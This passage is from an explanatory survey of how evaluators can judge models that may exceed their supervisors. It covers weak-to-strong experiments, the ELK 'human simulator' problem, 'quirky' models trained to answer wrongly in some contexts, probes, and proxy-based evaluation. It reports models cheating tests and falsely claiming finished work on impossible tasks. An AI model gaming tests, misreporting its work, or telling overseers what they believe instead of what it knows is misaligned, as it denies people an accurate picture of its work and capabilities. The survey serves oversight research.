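Good experimental practice can secure the first two assumptions, but not the others. Suppose 20% of a hard set has gold labels, and on that part the student is right 90% of the time and the supervisor 70%. Without an assumption linking accuracy on the labeled part to accuracy on the rest, the student's accuracy on the whole set could be anywhere from 18% to 98%, and the supervisor's anywhere from 14% to 94%. Grading more problems of the gradable kind would not narrow either range.

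### Why model supervisors may be too easy to surpass

Experiments that withhold known answers usually use a small model in place of the human supervisor. Burns and colleagues name two ways this could make their results too optimistic.

Future models may imitate people more easily than today's students imitate small models. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, so it gets plenty of practice at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes. The students in the experiments had no such practice at predicting a weaker model. The larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors, but this trend may not continue with a human supervisor.

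The training text also contains human-level answers. Simple science questions like those in SciQ, one of the test datasets, very probably appear in some form in the text GPT-4 learned from, so the weak labels may only have prompted the student to repeat what competent people had written. Knowledge beyond human level would not be in that text. A model would have to acquire it some other way, and it could be harder to elicit.

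#### A student that never saw labels

Burns and colleagues addressed the second problem with their image-classification experiment, in which AlexNet, with 56.6% accuracy, supervised two newer networks. These students had learned from unlabeled images by a method called DINO. The researchers left the networks unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top of each, using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 images. They then tested the classifiers on another 10,000 images.

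| Student | Trained on AlexNet's labels | Trained on the dataset's labels |
|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 63.7% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 64.2% | 74.9% |

Both students beat their supervisor, so the effect does not depend on the students having seen the answers before. This is good evidence that weak labels can draw out knowledge a model has never seen anyone express. It is much weaker evidence about exceeding human ability, because the tests used human labels for ordinary photographs, which people recognise well. A simple classifier on a fixed network may also have been unable to reproduce many of AlexNet's errors, in which case the experiment avoided the imitation problem.

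#### Changing the supervisor's errors

To study imitation, Burns and colleagues simulated supervisors that made different kinds of error. In each simulation they flipped enough gold labels to match a real weak model's error rate, but varied which ones. They flipped labels at random, or on the longest questions, the shortest questions, the questions a strong model was least sure of, or the questions it was most confidently right about.

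The students' results varied widely even though all the supervisors were equally accurate. When the errors fell on the longest questions, an easy pattern to spot, students learned those errors much faster than a real weak model's errors. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training.

When the researchers wrote the supervisor's answer into each question, even the confidence loss recovered only about 5% of the gap on average, down from about 80%. A method can therefore recover most of the gap with one supervisor and very little with another that is just as accurate.

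In a further experiment, Burns and colleagues took a supervisor whose errors the student could reproduce exactly, then added random errors to its labels. The student reached roughly the accuracy the supervisor had before the random errors were added, so it had removed the noise and kept most of the mistakes that followed a pattern. Other students that beat their supervisors may be doing the same.

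A student's gain over its supervisor can shrink on harder problems because the mix of the supervisor's errors changes. Suppose a supervisor is wrong on 30% of the graded problems, 20% through slips and 10% through false beliefs. A student that removes the slips but keeps the beliefs is right on 90%, compared with the supervisor's 70%. If the supervisor is wrong on 40% of some harder problems, 5% through slips and 35% through false beliefs, the same student is right on 65%, compared with the supervisor's 60%. An evaluator who expected another 20-point gain would overestimate the student's accuracy by 15 points, even though the student behaved the same way both times.

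Burns and colleagues suggest checking their results with human supervisors, such as third-grade children supervising a strong model. Human errors would make the test more realistic, but the model would still have been trained on plenty of text by people who know more than third-graders.

### The human simulator

Imitation is a problem even when every training label is correct. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine on screen while something terrible happens. The model's internal state may contain the information that the cameras are wrong, and the problem is how to train the model to report it.

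In the main example, cameras film a diamond to help protect it. People watch the footage and say whether the diamond is safe, and a model trains on their answers. This training could produce a *direct translator*, which reports what the predictor's internal state implies about the diamond, or a *human simulator*, which predicts what a person would conclude from the footage.

| What happened | What the footage shows | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
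|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touched the diamond | Diamond in place | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief took it in plain view | Empty stand | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief took it and put a picture in front of the camera | Diamond in place | Safe | Stolen | Safe |

Both models are always right on the first two rows, so more data of the same kind won't distinguish them. If the third kind of case appears in training with the human label, training penalizes the direct translator and rewards the simulator. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that leaving out every mistaken label only makes the two score equally, because training then doesn't favor the truth over what the questioner believes.

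The labels can't distinguish a model that reports what it knows from one that simulates the human labeller, so something else must determine which one training produces, and it may favour the simulator. Alignment Research Center's *ARC's first technical report* describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. If the two are very different, predicting the human may be simpler than learning that mapping.

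One proposed remedy was to reward models whose answers are hard to predict or vary with the predictor's internal state, since a simulator that only looks at the footage would ignore most of that state. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the simulator uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the explanations that a person would find consistent with the footage. Its answers then vary as much as required, but they are still guesses based on what a person could see.

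This worst-case argument shows that correct human labels can't rule out a simulator, but it doesn't show that training will produce one. Li and Cai use two worlds with identical data to make a similar point about judging a student and its supervisor without gold labels.

An evaluator can test whether a student is simply simulating its supervisor by grading it on problems where people are wrong and the gold label comes from elsewhere. A student that gets such problems right is doing something more, but it may still be simulating someone better informed. When small models supervise a large one and the withheld answers come from people, a student that predicts what a competent person would write scores just as well as one that works out the truth, so success in these experiments doesn't distinguish the two. Gold labels that no person could have supplied, such as a checked proof of an open problem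 or a later event that experts failed to predict, distinguish them much better.

### Models built to give wrong answers

Researchers can also build models that encode the right answer but output a wrong one, and test methods for recovering the right one. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 such models, one for each combination of eight base models and 12 sets of yes-or-no questions.

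Each model learned to answer in two ways. The training labels were correct when the question contained the name "Alice" and followed a plausible but wrong rule when it contained "Bob".

| Question | Rule for Bob's answer |
|---|---|
| Is this the correct sum? | Yes, if it equals the true sum with its first digit raised by one |
| Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | Yes, if its longitude is above zero |
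| Did this author write this book? | Yes, if the author's first name is correct |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Contradict, if the second contains a word like "not" or "never" |

Bob is like the clerk who divides by four. He makes the same mistake every time, so the model can learn his rule exactly.

The researchers then tried to read the correct answer from the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. They used a *probe*, a simple classifier that uses the activations from one layer to predict whether the answer is yes or no. They trained it only on Alice's questions from the easiest quarter of each set, then tested it on Bob's questions from the hardest quarter, where the model's own output follows the wrong rule.

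In Alice's contexts, the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so the probe could have learned to detect either. The same ambiguity exists between the direct translator and the human simulator, but here the researchers could use gold labels to check whether the probe had learned to detect the correct answer or the model's output.

Each probe's score is its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5. On hard questions, a probe that followed Bob's answers scored 0.53 on average, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts scored 0.87. The best method trained on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, recovering about 75% of the gap between those two scores. When only the name changed, and not the difficulty, it recovered 89%.

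Results varied widely around the average. The best method recovered 92% of the gap on hemispheres but 40% on science questions. Results also varied by layer, with probes on middle layers mostly tracking the truth and some on later layers following the model's output. Mallen and colleagues chose a layer with a rule that uses only results from the training context, so a real evaluator could apply it. But they designed the rule after seeing that middle layers transferred better, so it should be tested on new models.

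Contrast-consistent search needs no labels, so it could be fitted to questions nobody can grade. It looks for a pattern in the activations that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to one. It recovered 54% of the gap when fitted to Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when fitted to all the questions, including the hard ones from both contexts.

A warning that an answer is unreliable may also be enough for an evaluator. Mallen and colleagues recorded what the probes' outputs normally looked like on Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual the outputs were on new questions. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of up to 0.95, without using any examples of Bob's behaviour.

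These results are encouraging, and recovery tended to be better in more capable base models. But the researchers taught each model the correct answers under Alice's name, which nobody could do for a subject beyond human knowledge. The largest model also had only 12 billion parameters, and Bob's rules are much simpler than a person's beliefs. A probe trained on human labels could still find "what a person would believe" in a model that represents people well.

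Burns and colleagues found a related effect without planting a wrong rule. On a selection of their language datasets, a probe trained with gold labels on the original large model was 72% accurate. After the researchers trained the model on a weak supervisor's labels, a new probe trained with gold labels reached 78%, compared with 82% for a model trained fully on gold labels. Training on faulty labels had made the correct answers easier for a probe to extract, but the probe still needed gold labels to find them.

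Later work uses other kinds of hidden knowledge. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word never appeared in the training data or the prompt. They recovered it both by questioning the model and by examining its activations, and call the result a proof of concept. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona within the model to report on its internal state, in place of a separate probe. *MechELK* (2026) includes quirky models among its tests, but it describes a dataset of 1,200 factual questions. This does not match the 12 sets that Mallen and colleagues released, so scores on the two aren't comparable.

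For someone evaluating a student, a probe is most useful as additional evidence. Mallen and colleagues point out that it can help even if it is no more accurate than people or the model's output, as long as it makes different errors.

### Whether gradable tasks resemble the rest

What makes a problem gradable can also affect how well a student does on it. Developers can train a model on millions of problems if a program can check the answers. Yang and colleagues note that extending this training to open-ended tasks is harder because reliable rewards are scarce. Such tasks may also have several good answers, depending on context or long-term consequences. A student could therefore be far ahead of its supervisor on problems a program can check and no better than its supervisor on the rest.

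It is also reasonable to expect tasks beyond human ability to resemble the proxy tasks. Many problems are ungradable only because grading them would take too long. People can test the parts of a million-line program separately, and a student that understands those parts should have an advantage on the whole program. Reading carefully, doing algebra and noticing contradictions are useful in both kinds of task.

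An evaluator can test this to some extent by sorting problems by how hard they are to grade. Suppose the student leads its supervisor by 20 points on problems a program can check, by 12 on those an expert can grade in an hour, and by 4 on those a panel needs a week to grade. The lead on problems nobody can grade may then be zero or negative, and a result from the first group alone would be very misleading. A steady lead across all three groups would be much better evidence of transfer. Evaluators should not assume the lead will be steady, because the automated researchers' best method recovered only half as much of the gap on code as on chat, and another method brought no clear improvement on a production model.

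Some problems also become gradable later. An evaluator can record a student's answers to open questions now and score them once a proof, an experiment or an event settles the matter. No one could have graded those answers when the student gave them. But the questions that get settled soon are probably easier than the rest, so even this test uses a favourable sample.

### Why an easier task may not be enough

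Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that developers cannot rely on transfer from easier tasks when the stakes are high. They discuss using AI agents to research whether the next AI system is safe. Much of this research consists of what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

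A developer might try to train an agent on a proxy, a related task that is easier to grade than the true one. In one example from Bowkis and colleagues, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. An agent that learned to predict those results might understand what makes models behave as they do. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent has learned to predict bad measurements. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that the training proxy is no better than the evaluations it is based on.

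Strictly, they say, the case for transfer needs three things to be true:

- Doing well on the proxy reliably indicates doing well on the true task.
- That link survives the move from training to actual use.
- Performance itself survives the move.

They worry less about the move to actual use, because developers can keep training a model on new data. The main obstacle is the link between the tasks, which nobody can measure without grading the true task. They see two possible solutions: a theory good enough to predict how models generalise, or a better way to grade the true task, perhaps by splitting it into parts that people can judge.

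A student may be better than the proxy it trained on, as the experiments with weak supervisors show. This doesn't refute the argument, which is mainly about what the evaluator can know. The argument also doesn't show that transfer will fail.

Bowkis and colleagues did not test transfer themselves, but they cite developers' reports that bad behaviour increases as tasks get harder. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These results are decent evidence that behaviour can change when honest success is impossible, and an evaluator who used only solvable problems would have missed them.

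They also warn against counting results that depend on the same assumption as independent evidence. Suppose a student would fail on the true task, but each of five proxies has a 20% chance of giving a good result anyway. If those chances are independent, all five proxies mislead the evaluator about one time in 3,000. If the proxies all rest on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and all mislead when it is false, the risk is at least 10%. The five good results would look equally convincing in both cases.

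How much this matters depends on the field. In physics, later experiments expose many mistakes, so a wrong judgement about transfer is eventually discovered. Bowkis and colleagues worry that a mistaken safety assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

### The case for many varied proxies

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, are more hopeful. They propose replacing the single proxy with a large and varied collection. Each proxy has a set of problems, a measure of error and a maximum acceptable error. The developer trains the model on some of the proxies, and the evaluator tests it on others it has never encountered.

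One example is a self-driving car that learns to imitate people. Model A is slightly better than Model B at predicting how people drive on wide roads, but worse at avoiding rare hazards. A may still have the lower average imitation error because hazards are so rare. If hazard avoidance has its own proxy and its own limit, doing better on wide roads can't compensate for failing to avoid hazards.

Holding out whole proxies tests whether the student has learned only the quirks of the training proxies, which new problems from a familiar proxy cannot test. If it has, it should do worse on the held-out proxies.

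Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua calculate how much testing this takes. Let ε be the largest acceptable share of proxies on which the student exceeds the error limit by more than a margin γ, and let δ be the acceptable risk of passing a student that does worse than this. The evaluator draws

n = 2 ln(1/δ) / ε proxies, with k = ln 2 / (2γ²) problems from each,

and passes the student only if its measured error is within the limit on every proxy. With ε and δ at 5% and γ at 10 percentage points, this takes 120 proxies with 35 problems each, or 4,200 gold labels.

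The test uses enough problems to expose a serious violation at least half the time. If more than 5% of proxies have such a violation, each draw has more than a 2.5% chance of exposing one, and the chance that all 120 pass is below 0.975¹²⁰, or about 4.8%. A student exactly at its limit will often fail by chance, so a good student needs some margin.

This certificate is valid only if the evaluator draws the proxies at random from a collection that represents the intended task, and has not used them to choose the student. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that nobody knows how to build such a collection reliably. Many of the proxies may be near-duplicates. An AI system could generate proxies, but it might have the same blind spots as the student. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also leave open how many training proxies a student needs before it does well on new ones.

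A more basic problem for tasks beyond human ability is that the collection can't include requirements nobody can grade, because every proxy needs a trustworthy way to measure error. Suppose 30% of the requirements that matter can't be graded. If the certificate holds for the other 70%, the student could still seriously violate gradable requirements that make up as much as 3.5% of the total. With the ungradable ones included, it could violate up to 33.5%.

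The hopeful case therefore depends on having a faithful collection of proxies and a reason to think that the ungradable requirements are like the ones in it. Bowkis and colleagues' case holds only if neither of the two ways out they identify is available yet. A large collection of proxies doesn't provide either way out, but it does let evaluators see some failures of transfer. If a student fails on new kinds of gradable task, there is little reason to trust it on ungradable ones. If it passes, the evaluator has better evidence than any single proxy could provide, especially if the held-out tasks include the ones that were hardest to grade.

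### What each proxy supports

The sources of evidence differ in what they add to the supervisor's judgement and in how far beyond the tested tasks a good result applies. Combining them helps most when they depend on different people, models and assumptions.

| Proxy | What is independent of the supervisor | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld answers | The gold labels, if their source knows more than the supervisor | The student can overcome this supervisor's errors on this task | Whether it would overcome human errors, or go beyond the people who wrote the answers |
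| Proof checkers and unit tests | The mechanical verdict, but not the formal statement or the choice of tests | The student can solve these problems, including some that people have not solved | Whether the statement or tests capture the real question, and whether the skill extends to work no program can check |
| Games and recorded outcomes | The result or event, if nobody's decision changed it or kept it off the record | The student plays or predicts better than the people it competed with | Individual moves, missing outcomes and questions that no event will settle |
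| Stronger experts | Their extra knowledge, where their training differs from the supervisor's | The student beats its supervisor on problems the experts can judge | Performance above the experts' level, and mistakes the experts share with the supervisor |
| Statistical estimators | The gold labels they use, if any; the rest is an assumption about errors | A more precise estimate of accuracy on problems like those in the sample | Errors that the labellers share, and problems unlike those in the sample |
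| Consistency checks | The relation that correct answers must satisfy | The student makes few errors of the kind that cause contradictions | Whether its consistent answers are right |
| Criticism | Evidence that critics bring from outside the supervisor's beliefs | These critics found no error that they could prove to these judges | Errors that the critics miss or the judges share |
| Probes of activations | The student's internal state, but not the labels used to train the probe | The student may hold information that its answers don't reveal | Whether the probe tracks the truth or what a person would believe |
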